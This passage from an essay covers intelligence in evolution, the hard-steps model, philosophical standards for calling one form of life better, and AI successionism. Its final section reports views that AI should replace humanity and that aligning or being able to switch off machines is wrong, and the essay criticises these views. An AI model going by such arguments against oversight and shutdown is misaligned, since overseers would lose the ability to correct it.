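Other experiments found the same trade-off when flies adapted to conditions that did not favor learning. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) reports that flies bred for long life were almost 40 percent worse at learning when young. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies that adapted to poor food also became worse learners. The New York Times (2014) reported that male flies lost learning ability within a few dozen generations when experimenters forced them into monogamy, so that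 they no longer had to fight off rivals or choose among females.

Faster learning doesn't always bring large disadvantages. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps bred for fast learning that lived as long and laid as many eggs as ordinary wasps. Their learning drifted back toward normal when selection stopped, which suggests a small disadvantage that those measurements missed. Intelligence is thus subject to the same kind of trade-off as eyesight in cave fish.

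### Do large brains protect against extinction?

An adult human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses nearly 20 percent of its energy. Many biologists have supposed that large brains make up for this energy use by helping animals cope with unfamiliar dangers. If so, large-brained species should be less likely to go extinct.

In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) tested whether brain size affects extinction risk across 474 species. They took each species' threat level from the Red List, the standard international register of endangered species, and used a statistical method to separate direct links between traits from indirect ones. Brain size had no direct effect on risk in mammals as a whole. But mammals with large brains for their size had longer pregnancies, weaned their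 young later and had smaller litters. Longer pregnancies and later weaning were linked to a higher risk of extinction, because slow breeders recover slowly from hunting. Among primates, larger brains were also directly linked to higher risk.

The fossil record suggests that relatively large brains helped mammals avoid extinction. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammals with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. The living species had brains 53 percent larger than extinct species of similar size after allowing for differences between major groups, and 14 percent larger after a fuller correction for kinship. The University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes a study by Eric Abelson of 224 carnivore species over 40 million years.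 Species with relatively large brains were less likely to die out, except among the largest-bodied tenth, where brain size made little difference.

Abelson thinks humans have changed what makes a species vulnerable, since intelligence can't save an animal whose habitat is gone. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because human hunters probably contributed to many of the extinctions that Dembitzer's group studied. A large brain may have helped animals avoid people with spears but not people with guns and bulldozers. In any case, a large brain has been an advantage in some environments and a burden in others.

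### Replaying the tape of life

Even an ability with serious drawbacks might evolve repeatedly if it is useful in enough ways of life, but Gould thought a replay of evolution would almost certainly not produce anything like human intelligence. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he asked readers to imagine the history of life starting again from the time of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about 508 million years old. He thought nobody could have predicted which of those early animals would leave descendants. If the small swimmer *Pikaia*, which he took for an early relative of the vertebrates, had died out with its kin, there might have been no fish, apes or people.

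The British paleontologist Simon Conway Morris studied the same fossils and came to the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he argued from convergence, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits, as octopuses and vertebrates did with camera-like eyes. He thought that only a few ways of life work well, that species evolve into them again and again, and that being intelligent is one of them. On this view, a replay of evolution would produce different species but eventually something much like us.

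Lenski's frozen bacteria let researchers replay evolution on a small scale, which nobody can do with the history of animals. The twelve populations became fitter in broadly similar ways, as Conway Morris might have expected. But after more than 31,000 generations, only one had evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in every flask from the start. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski restarted that population from samples of different ages. Some cells from generation 20,000 or later evolved the ability again, but none from earlier generations did. This rare ability apparently depended on mutations that the population had already acquired.

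Is intelligence a common evolutionary improvement or a rare one? The crow lineage separated from ours about 320 million years ago, and crows lack the layered cortex of mammals. Yet they make tools, learn from one another and recognize individuals. *Time in mind* credits crows and apes with similar abilities to remember particular events and plan ahead. The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago, and about two-thirds of an octopus's neurons lie outside its brain. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* describes octopuses and their relatives as mostly solitary and short-lived, yet able to use tools, navigate and solve problems. This counts against the popular theory that animals become clever only by living in complicated societies.

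The evidence supports Conway Morris on flexible learning and problem solving, which evolved repeatedly in very different brains, but it supports him much less well on human-like intelligence. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* adds elephants and whales to the list of animals with ape-like abilities but notes that human-like intelligence appeared late and only once. Several clever lineages also don't amount to a driven trend, since most lineages have stayed simple.

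### The hard-steps model

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of humanity's arrival suggests it was unlikely. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, and the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years. Carter saw no reason why the time evolution needs to produce intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to live on a much younger planet. If it usually takes far longer than the Sun lasts, almost no planet will produce it, but any observers must live on one of the rare exceptions, where it probably appeared fairly late in the star's life.

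Carter attributed the delay to a few "hard" steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) he describes a hard step as one that is against the odds within the time allowed. Suppose five steps must happen in order, each takes 100 billion years on average, and a planet stays habitable for 5.6 billion. The chance that all five happen in time is about 1 in 230 million. On the lucky planets where n such steps are all complete by time T, the chance that they were already complete at an earlier time t is

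P = (t/T)ⁿ

and the last step happens on average at

t = nT / (n + 1)

One hard step should therefore finish about halfway through the habitable period, and the last of five should finish about 83 percent of the way through. Carter at first proposed one or two steps, because he expected life on Earth to last as long as the Sun. Later work suggests that rising heat or a shortage of carbon dioxide will end life on Earth in about a billion years. On that estimate, humans arrived 82 percent of the way through, close to the 83 percent expected for five steps.

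*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, many-celled animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The model predicts gaps of about 0.93 billion years between steps, close to the actual average of 0.84 billion. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because nobody knows exactly how long the Earth will stay habitable. Three steps fit best if life has 1.5 billion years left, and nine fit best if it has half a billion.

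When an evolutionary step is known to have happened only once, people usually infer that it was improbable. Mills and colleagues give other explanations. One is that the step happened more than once but the evidence disappeared. About 100 million years ago, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own light-gathering structures from bacteria, much as the ancestors of plants had done more than a billion years ago. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out in the remote past, biologists would think the event had happened only once. Another is that the first lineage to take a step keeps later ones from getting established, as the first oxygen-producing bacteria may have done by outcompeting them. A successful lineage can also destroy the conditions in which it arose. Oxygen ended the chemistry in which life began, so life could not easily begin a second time.

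Mills and colleagues also explain why humans came so late. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably held that much for only the last 9 percent of Earth's history. An open fire needs about 88 percent of today's level. On their account, changes in the planet made a series of evolutionary steps possible, and each step followed reasonably soon. They don't claim to have refuted Carter. They propose checking the air of Earth-like planets around other stars, where oxygen should be common if they are right and rare if photosynthesis was a hard step.

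Carter thought it hard to find a good reason why humans could not have appeared a billion years ago, and the oxygen record provides one. But it doesn't show that humans were likely to appear once they could. Animals have had breathable air for some 400 million years, and as far as anyone knows only one species has built machines. Mills and colleagues reply that *Homo sapiens* may have shut out competitors, including Neanderthals. This might explain why only one such species exists now, but not why none existed for nearly all of those 400 million years.

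### Adapting without new genes

So far intelligence looks like any other adaptation, with costs, a patchy distribution and a value that depends on the surroundings. But unlike most adaptations, which suit particular environments, it helps its owner work out what a new environment requires. A polar bear's coat took many generations of selection to evolve. People whose ancestors had evolved in the tropics were hunting in Arctic Siberia at least 30,000 years ago because they had learned to sew coats, which they could take off in summer. Humans have since settled deserts, rainforests and high mountains with relatively small changes to their bodies.

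Intelligence alone doesn't achieve this. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where the local Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha also ate, but they didn't prepare it properly and died despite eating their fill. A third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses this case to argue that humans owe their success to cumulative culture. This is Turgot's growing stock of knowledge, including practical skills such as preparing nardoo, and no individual could invent all of it in a lifetime.

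A 2007 experiment supports him. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-year-old children. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning a solution by watching someone else. Other animals imitate too. *Cephalopod Behavior* recounts the biologist Allan Wilson's argument that learned habits speed up evolution in many large-brained species. But humans have accumulated far more learned skills than any other animal.

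Intelligence also lets people pursue goals that selection never favored, which a tapeworm can't do. Selection made sex pleasant because it leads to children, and people invented contraception to have sex without children. Some people give up having a family to study mathematics or live as monks.

By Legg and Hutter's definition, humans are more capable than any other animal, because they can achieve more kinds of goals in more kinds of places. This is a good reply to anyone who calls intelligence just one more adaptation, but it doesn't follow that every lineage would gain from more intelligence. Learning helps most where conditions change too fast for genes to keep up but slowly enough that what an animal learns stays useful. No one knows how long the human advantage will last, either. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, while a typical mammal species lasts around a million years.

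The reply also gives little reason to think that more intelligent beings are better, because its definition of intelligence counts success at any goal. Knowledge of chemistry helps a doctor and a poisoner equally. Whether more intelligent beings also tend to choose better goals is a separate question. Hunting and other direct exploitation threaten or burden 228 of the 474 mammal species that Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues studied. People exploit these animals with the same planning, tools and shared knowledge that they use to protect endangered species.

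## By what standard could one form of life be better than another?

Humans come first if we rank living things by how many kinds of goals they can achieve, but bacteria come first if we rank them by how long their group has lasted. Each ranking is correct by its own standard, so anyone who calls one form of life better than another has to name a standard and give a reason for using it.

### Ayala's definition of progress

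In work begun in 1974, the Spanish-American geneticist Francisco Ayala defined progress as systematic change in a feature along an evolutionary sequence, with later members showing improvement in that feature over earlier ones. Moya and Latorre (2024), in *Francisco J. Ayala*, stress that "better" need not be a moral term here, because something can be better or worse at a task without being good or bad. Desmond, in *The Selectionist Rationale for Evolutionary Progress*, quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober's shorter formula, "progress = directional change + values".

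In his essay for CARTA, Ayala adds that progress may be uniform or not. A feature whose values over time are 1, 2, 3 and 4 progresses uniformly, while one whose values are 1, 3, 2 and 4 makes net progress despite a setback. Progress may also be general or limited to a particular lineage or period. Biologists can measure all this, but the measurements don't show that 4 is better than 1. If the feature is the number of kinds of parasite living on an animal, the same rise is a change for the worse. Ayala therefore held that science can't settle whether a change is an improvement.

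### How biological standards rank bacteria, beetles and humans

Biologists have proposed many standards all the same. Here is how five of them rank three familiar forms of life:

| Standard | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the group | Bacteria | Beetles | Humans |
| Number of individuals | Bacteria | Beetles | Humans |
| Kinds of cells in the body | Humans | Beetles | Bacteria |
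| Control over and independence of the environment | Humans | Beetles | Bacteria |
| Gathering and using information | Humans | Beetles | Bacteria |

Judging by survival and numbers reverses the order that the other standards give, so nobody could have chosen these two to favor humans. Bacteria have existed for more than 3.5 billion years, beetles for about 300 million and *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000. The comparison is a little unfair, since bacteria are one of the main divisions of life and humans are a single species. If we compare individuals instead, a bacterium may last less than an hour before it divides, while a person can live for 80 years.

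In *On the Darwinian View of Progress* (London Review of Books, 1992), the economist Amartya Sen asks why survival should count as an achievement at all. He imagines tyrants who keep a variant of *Homo sapiens* in inhuman conditions until it evolves into a population of useful slaves who survive doggedly and breed very fast. This is progress by the standard of survival and reproduction, but hardly anyone would accept it as such. Sen notes that people already do much the same to the animals they eat. Chickens now outnumber humans by about three to one, and many of them spend their short lives in crowded sheds.

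The archaeologist Gordon Childe proposed population growth as an objective measure of human progress. The biologist Julian Huxley replied in *Evolution* (1942) that houseflies probably outnumber people, that a single species of bacteria probably outnumbers any kind of many-celled animal, and that no population can grow forever on a finite Earth. The ranking also changes with what we count. Biologists have named about 400,000 species of beetle, far more than species of bacteria, though Moya and Latorre regard bacteria and the similar single-celled archaea as the most diverse organisms.

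Complexity is harder to pin down. Humans have more kinds of cells than beetles, but a beetle goes through a more elaborate life cycle, as larva, pupa and adult. Moya and Latorre favor measuring complexity in genomes, because a good measure needs a precise definition, has to be practical to apply and must work for every organism. One such measure, from the physicist Christoph Adami, compares the genomes of many members of a population position by position. Each position holds one of four DNA letters. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the population with each letter, the position carries

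I = 2 + Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits

A position in the genome scores 2 bits if everyone has the same letter there, because selection has probably removed the alternatives, and 0 if all four letters are equally common. The genome's total is the sum of these scores. The definition is clear and isn't designed to favor humans, but it gives no reason to think that a higher total is better.

De Cesare tentatively suggests evolvability as a standard for progress in life as a whole. Bacteria might rank high by that standard, since they multiply fast and can pick up genes from unrelated cells.

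### Julian Huxley's criterion

Huxley wanted an objective standard that would still explain why people call some organisms higher. He proposed to examine "so-called higher" organisms, find out what they have in common, and then check whether evolution had repeatedly produced it. He ruled out survival as the standard, because simple organisms survive too, and thought complexity was not enough, because many complex groups had died out.

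He then looked at what he called dominant groups, which branch into many forms while their competitors decline. In the sea, trilobites gave way to sea scorpions, then to jawless armored vertebrates and then to fish. On land, reptiles gave way to mammals. Huxley found that later dominant groups had more control over their surroundings than earlier ones, or more independence from changes in them. Fish swim more powerfully than trilobites did. The shelled egg freed reptiles from breeding in water, and mammals keep a steady body temperature. He therefore defined evolutionary progress as a rise in the upper level of control and independence. He did not count a specialization if it closed off further advance, as he thought wings did for birds.

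The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had already objected that talk of progress reflects a tendency of "man to pat himself on the back". Huxley answered that a philosophical tapeworm would have to agree with him, because it would see that it belonged to a degenerate line with no prospect of advance. But the tapeworm would only have to agree that humans have more control and independence, and could still ask why those matter more than an easy life as a parasite.

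Haldane's suspicion was largely justified. Huxley began with organisms that people already called higher, so it isn't surprising that his standard put humans at the top. Dominant groups were also supposed to branch into many forms, and humans hadn't, so he made an exception and let complex social life and division of labor count instead. Independence doesn't clearly favor humans either. Some bacteria form spores that survive boiling, and others live in rock far underground, while people depend on other organisms for food and oxygen. Still, a biased choice of standard doesn't make the standard wrong. Humans do control their surroundings in more ways than any other animal, even if humans chose that measure.

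Ayala's example, the ability to gather and process information, has a better rationale, because information is useful for many tasks. A bacterium can sense whether food is getting more concentrated as it swims. Some beetles have heat sensors that lead them to burning forests, where their larvae feed on the scorched wood. Humans build telescopes and write down what they see. Ayala presented this ability as one criterion among many, though few criteria would favor humans more. Desmond points out that selection wouldn't always favor it, since it would be a waste in an unchanging environment. Its usefulness also makes it valuable as a means, but we would still need to specify the end it serves.

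### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move without explanation from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. The argument "humans gather more information than beetles, so humans are better than beetles" has the same gap. It depends on the further premise that gathering more information makes a form of life better, and nobody can establish that premise just by studying humans and beetles.

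Logicians have found trivial exceptions to the rule that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is". From "beetles are insects" it follows that either beetles are insects or we ought to worship them. But such conclusions give no guidance. In *Evolutionary Success*, McShea argues that even if we somehow discovered that nature valued complexity, we could still value simplicity without contradiction.

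Julian Huxley tried to respect the gap, with mixed success. He wrote that people have to make their own purposes and can't find them in evolution. Yet he thought the past direction of evolution could guide them, and warned that if they abandoned it they would have no more hope of being in "the main line of evolutionary progress" than a sea urchin. This warning gives people a reason to continue the trend only if they already want to be in the main line.

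The English philosopher G. E. Moore made a related attack on Herbert Spencer, who had seen evolution as development from the uniform to the varied. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore argued that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define in other terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains that he accused anyone who denied this of "the naturalistic fallacy". It is silly to ask whether a bachelor is unmarried, because the definition answers the question, but it is sensible to ask whether more evolved conduct is good, so "more evolved" can't simply mean "good". Moore also noted that people in his day cited Europeans' displacement of Native Americans as a case of the higher surviving the lower, when it showed only that Europeans could kill Native Americans more easily than Native Americans could kill them.

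Moore admitted that Spencer was inconsistent and in places treated pleasure as the good. On that view, the degree of evolution could at most be a sign of value, and even then Spencer would have had to prove that what is more evolved is generally more pleasant. Moore's test also proves less than he thought. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. But chemists had evidence that the two were the same, and Spencer had no comparable evidence about evolution and goodness.

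Thomas Henry Huxley, Julian's grandfather and Darwin's most famous defender, had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In his 1893 Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, he accepted that moral feelings had evolved but pointed out that immoral ones had too. "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist", he said. He blamed much of the confusion on the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" suggests "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, he noted, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red.

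Huxley went further and said that social progress means checking natural selection at every step and putting an ethical process in its place. Huxley had earlier thought that evolution and social progress were converging, according to Goslee in *Evolution, Ethics, and Equivocation*. Spencer and the writer Leslie Stephen criticized the lecture at once, as Seth recounts in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893). People can without contradiction resist evolution with moral feelings that evolution gave them, just as evolved creatures can use contraception. But Huxley was wrong to say that virtue is opposed in all respects to success in the struggle for existence, since helping others often helps the helper's family or group to survive.

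### The evolutionary ethicists' best reply

Nuccetelli, in *Moral Knowledge*, notes that evolutionary theorists now seem able to say that their challenge to ethics doesn't depend on defining "good" as "evolved" or deriving duties from facts about evolution. In its strongest form, which the philosopher Sharon Street set out in 2006, the challenge is to our reasons for trusting moral beliefs. Parents who believe that they ought to care for their children leave more descendants, whether or not the belief is true. If selection would have given us the belief in either case, our having it is poor evidence that it is true. If that applies to moral beliefs generally, we have no reliable access to a standard of value independent of evolution.

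Sen considers a simpler version of this argument and replies that we can use our faculties for purposes other than those they evolved for. Color vision may have helped our ancestors find prey, but we can use it to enjoy Cézanne. Likewise, people can use reasoning that evolved for survival to ask whether survival is what matters. This is right as far as it goes, but Street can reply that selection helps explain why eyesight is accurate, since an animal that saw predators where there were none, or missed real ones, would leave fewer descendants. It is much less clear why believing moral truths would have helped our ancestors more than believing useful moral falsehoods.

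Street concludes that values depend on the attitudes of beings who value things, not that nothing is valuable. Her argument also doesn't support the view that more evolved means better, because selection may have shaped our admiration for intelligence and power too.

### Standards from ethics

Sen says that progress can be judged by the excellence of the creatures or by the quality of the lives they can lead. He mentions that male primates who fight over females have much larger canine teeth than males of monogamous species. The teeth help them reproduce, but there is no reason to think that these males live better.

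In philosophy, welfare means how well a life goes for the one living it. Some philosophers think it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, others of getting what one wants, and others of a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. On most of these views, a bacterium has no welfare, a beetle may have a little, and a human can have a great deal. But a being with a great capacity for welfare can still fare badly. A prisoner under torture has the same capacity as a happy person, and a being that could feel more joy than we do might also be able to suffer more.

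The philosopher Roger Crisp imagines a soul choosing between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster, which has only the mildest pleasure but can last as long as the soul likes. Suppose a year as Haydn contains 100 units of welfare and a year as the oyster 0.01. Haydn lived for 77 years, so the oyster's total passes his after 770,000 years. Anyone who would still choose Haydn thinks that some goods count for more than any amount of mild pleasure, or that welfare doesn't simply add up over time.

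Moral status is how much a being's interests count, which is separate from how good the being is at anything. A newborn can do far less than an adult, yet most people give both the same status. Peter Singer argues that equal interests deserve equal consideration, so a mouse's pain counts as much as an equally bad human pain. Shelly Kagan thinks that beings with more developed minds have higher status, so the human's pain counts for more. If Kagan is right, some possible beings would rank above us. Others hold that status stops rising once a being can reason and take responsibility for its actions.

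Perfectionists judge a life by how far it develops valuable capacities. Thomas Hurka, for example, emphasizes knowledge and the successful pursuit of complicated goals. Julian Huxley switched to such a standard when he turned from animals to people, for whom he thought progress meant "increases of aesthetic, intellectual, and spiritual experience and satisfaction". By this standard humans rank far above beetles, and a successor with deeper understanding could rank above humans. The weak point is that humans drew up the list of capacities and put on it what humans do well, which invites Haldane's objection again. A perfectionist can answer that some reasons for valuing knowledge don't depend on who has it. Some perfectionists instead judge each creature by how far it develops what is characteristic of its own kind. That avoids the bias, but it gives no way to compare a flourishing human with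 a flourishing beetle.

### Good of its kind

In 1956 the British philosopher Peter Geach argued that "good" works like "big" and unlike "red". A red car is red and is a car. But a big flea is big only for a flea, and is tiny next to a small elephant. In the same way, Geach thought, a thing can be good only as a particular kind of thing, such as a knife, a wolf or a human, so we need to know what it is before we can say what would make it good.

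Philippa Foot developed this into an account of living things in *Natural Goodness* (2001). Deer need to run fast to escape, so a slow deer is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so there is something wrong with a wolf that eats from the kill without joining the hunt. She thought that humans need virtues such as keeping promises in a similar way. On this view, a good wolf and a good human each meet the standard for their own kind, and it makes no sense to ask which is better.

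This is the most serious philosophical argument for calling successors only different. But things can belong to more than one kind. A wolf and a human are both hunters, and one can be the better hunter. If a successor and a human were both neighbors, judges or parents, we could compare them in those roles, and the comparison might cover much of what people care about.

### Incommensurability and parity

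Standards often conflict. McShea writes that different bases for judging success are incommensurate, which means we can't infer anything about success by one from success by another. A species that wipes out its competitors may succeed by the standard of what evolution promotes and fail by human values. He warns against changing standards partway through an argument, for example by citing first population growth and then population control as signs of human success.

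Conflicting standards don't rule out every comparison. Suppose we score three forms of life on welfare and knowledge: A gets 5 and 3, B gets 4 and 2, and C gets 3 and 6. A is better than B on both counts, however we weigh them. Between A and C, it depends on the weights. If welfare gets weight w and knowledge gets 1 − w, then

A = 3 + 2w

C = 6 − 3w

and A comes out ahead when w is above 0.6. People who disagree about the exact weight can still agree on the ranking if they all put it above 0.6, or all below.

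Sometimes there may be no correct weights. The philosopher Ruth Chang asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Many people would say neither. But if the two were equal, a slightly more creative Mozart would have to be more creative than Michelangelo, and that doesn't seem right. Other philosophers conclude that the two can't be compared. Chang replies that Mozart can obviously be compared with a very bad sculptor, whom he surpasses. If that sculptor improved bit by bit until he was as good as Michelangelo, it is hard to believe that one small improvement would make the comparison impossible. She infers that two things can also be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Critics such as John Broome think that "more creative" is merely vague in such cases.

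If Chang is right, humans and some successors might be on a par. Neither would be better, and small improvements in the successors wouldn't change that. But the sculptor's case shows that one can still be clearly better than the other when the differences are large, so humans need not be on a par with every successor.

### Why the opposite argument fails

The opposite conclusion, that successors could only be different from humans, doesn't follow even if evolution is not progress and successors would be one more outcome of it. In the simple model of Gould's argument, lineages above the floor were as likely to fall as to rise, yet after four steps some were at 4 and others at 0.

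Natural selection can also make lives worse. Suppose a mutation gives animals lifelong joint pain but makes them more fertile. Selection may spread it, and by the standard of welfare the descendants will then be worse off than their ancestors, although evolution produced both. Successors to humanity could likewise have better lives or treat others more justly than humans do, whatever trends the history of life shows. Hume's point that a conclusion about value needs a premise about value applies to Spencer's argument, and equally to the argument that successors would be only different because evolution is not progress, since denying that one thing is better than another is also a conclusion about value.

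Because evolution shows no general progress, people who expect humanity's successors to be better can't appeal to a trend and have to argue from the successors' own features.

### What "only different" would need

A defender of "only different" could add the premise that nothing is really better than anything else. This makes the argument valid, but it also implies that kind successors would be no better than ones that tortured for fun, which few people who reject talk of higher beings would accept. Preferring humans, a kind of partiality that Bernard Williams defended, doesn't show that successors would be only different, since people can be loyal to their own kind while admitting that others are better.

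A more promising addition is the premise that all value is value for some being. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Christine Korsgaard argues that nothing can be important without being important to someone. Food is good for the beetle that eats it, and music for the person who enjoys it. If we ask whether humans matter more than beetles, Korsgaard replies "to whom?", because there is no viewpoint outside all creatures from which to answer. McShea reaches a similar conclusion by tracing values to the shared feelings of a species. If black widow spiders could make value judgments, he writes, they would disagree with us about how to treat mates, and no principle would settle who was right.

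This still isn't enough to show that successors could only be different. Even if every good is good for someone, we can often compare how much is at stake for different beings. A horse burning in a stable is worse off than a person with a stubbed toe, though each pain is bad only for the one who feels it. The defender therefore also has to claim that such comparisons are impossible between humans and successors, which is hard to believe if successors could suffer. And if values come from human feelings, humans can apply them to successors. By those values, honest and gentle successors could be better than we are, even if they cared nothing for honesty or gentleness.

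## Do the arguments that AI is the next stage of evolution hold?

Some people still appeal to a trend, and they extend it well beyond biology. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes AI successionists as people who regard AI as "the next step in cosmic evolution" and think it wrong to restrain the machines or even to align them with human values. Their reasons differ widely, and those that don't depend on evolution are usually better.

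### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began his argument in *Mind Children* (1988) with culture, the knowledge that humans inherit alongside their genes and keep in libraries and computers as well as in their heads. He argued that culture still depends on people to maintain it, but that machines do more of this work every year. Once machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves, he predicted, "our DNA will find itself out of a job", because culture will be able to continue without human bodies.

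Samuel Butler had imagined something similar in 1863, but Moravec gave figures. Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of the book for The New Yorker, reports Moravec's estimate that the computation a dollar buys had grown a trillionfold since the beginning of the century. That is about 40 doublings in 88 years, or one every 2.2 years. This is a driven trend, because engineers and their customers were all pushing in the same direction. It therefore supports a forecast better than the growth of brains in a few animal lineages does, but only a forecast of capability.

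Moravec wrote that humanity's "own artificial progeny" will usurp it, yet he said that what awaits us is not oblivion. The word "progeny" conveys his approval. Most people hope that their children will outlive them and do well, so being replaced by our children sounds less like a defeat. But machines would inherit our knowledge, and a conqueror can inherit that too. Parents also usually love their children, raise them for years and expect to die anyway, and the children don't need to get rid of their parents to thrive.

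The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, uses the same comparison. In a 2025 interview with The Wall Street Journal, he asked whether you would want a button that turns your child off if it does the wrong thing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a good answer when he interviewed Sutton. He said that the Nazis were human, and that we would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis however closely related they were to us. He added that parents try to teach their children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. If AI systems are like children, that is a reason to work on their values before giving them power.

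Moravec also had an argument that doesn't depend on evolution. Much of what a person learns in a lifetime disappears at death, and he thought people could avoid this by moving their minds into machines. He imagined a robot surgeon that simulates the brain on a computer, one thin layer at a time. The patient presses a button to switch between each layer of tissue and its simulation. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer. People who want to live longer have a reason to want this, provided the simulation is conscious and is still the same person.

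Leithauser noticed how quickly Moravec passed over consciousness. When Moravec describes how to train a robot, he proposes calling its success messages "pleasure" and its danger messages "pain", and then drops the quotation marks. But a robot that backs away from a staircase because of a danger message may feel no pain.

At the end of the book, Moravec wrote that evolution is blind to the future but that humans "can choose goals for ourselves". He recommended the goal of seeing further ahead. A chosen goal is a more solid basis for his argument than a trend, because readers can ask whether the goal is good. But people who can choose their goals could also choose a future in which their descendants still carry DNA.

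### From dust to design

Sutton told Patel that the universe has had four great stages. Dust gathered into stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, just as two parents can make an intelligent child while knowing nothing about intelligence. Sutton expects people to understand the minds they design, which would let people change them faster and in more ways, and he expects those minds to design others later.

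On this account, AI isn't the next stage of biological evolution, because design replaces replication. We can therefore infer little about the next stage from whether natural selection improved things in the past. The stages don't form any other kind of trend either, because each step had a different cause from the one before. Gravity pulled dust into stars, while selection shaped living things. Someone could equally well end the list with nuclear weapons, which are also designed, new to the planet, and a product of life.

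It is also doubtful that AI is designed in Sutton's sense. Developers write the procedure by which a system learns, but training sets billions of numbers inside it, and researchers understand only part of what those numbers do. Patel made this point when he spoke of giving power to "entities we don't fully understand". In this respect, today's systems are more like Sutton's example of a child than his example of a building.

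*AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026) describes a comparable scheme by the physicist Max Tegmark. Life 1.0, such as a tree or an insect, changes almost entirely through evolution. Life 2.0, which is mostly humans, can learn and pass on ideas. Life 3.0 could also rebuild its own hardware. The numbers measure how much of itself a being can redesign, not how good it is, and a being that can rewrite its own values can make them worse.

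Sutton's approval depends on a different inference. In the summary of his February 10, 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he wrote that people can see AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step", and that if they do, they should embrace it with courage and pride.

### From "inevitable" to "welcome"

Sutton gave Patel four reasons for thinking that AI or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us:

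1. No government or organization speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things gain resources and power.

The four reasons are plausible, but the conclusion follows only if all of them are true. If each has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 41 percent.

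The second and third arguments look stronger now than they did ten years ago. The first shows that humanity has no single decision-maker, but people sometimes hold back a technology anyway. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, although there is no world government to forbid it. AI is harder to hold back because it is far more profitable than cloning. The fourth argument fits the history of humans and other animals better than it fits relations among humans, since the cleverest people seldom run countries. An intelligent machine might not want power, though one with ambitious goals would probably find it useful.

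If succession is inevitable, nobody has a duty to prevent it, but it may still be terrible. Death is also inevitable, and most of us try to accept it, but few of us celebrate it, and we pay doctors to postpone it. Even if some kind of succession is inevitable, people may be able to influence which kind happens and how soon.

Sutton partly agrees. He told Patel that the outcomes could be good or bad, that change should be voluntary, and that we can choose whether to celebrate the machines as our offspring or recoil from them. But NUS reports that he said at an event in Singapore that the outcome would be an "unalloyed good". His four reasons support at most the claim that succession will happen, not that it will be good.

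He has other reasons for welcoming it, which don't depend on evolution or inevitability. He thinks humanity's record is poor and the present state of the world "pretty bad", so he is open to change. He also thinks it is aggressive to insist that the future go one's own way, since people want different futures and will fight over them. Patel replied that someone living under the tsar had good reason to want change, but should still have asked what kind before supporting the Bolsheviks. The objection to imposing a future also applies to building successors, which would impose a future on everyone who doesn't want them.

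Samuel's article includes a blunter answer from Sutton, that the winner should be "whoever wins". This makes "better" mean "fitter", so no winner could be the wrong one. By this standard, a virus that killed every thinking being on Earth would deserve to win. So would humans who permanently banned advanced AI, so the standard gives nobody a reason to side with the machines before the outcome is known.

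Vox also includes objections from Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh. In a 2024 essay, Vallor argued that people who call AI "superhuman" have first reduced human intelligence to completing tasks efficiently. Machines then rank higher because this definition leaves out things like caring for others and taking responsibility for them. This is a strong objection to ranking beings by productivity, but it leaves open whether a machine could ever care for anyone.

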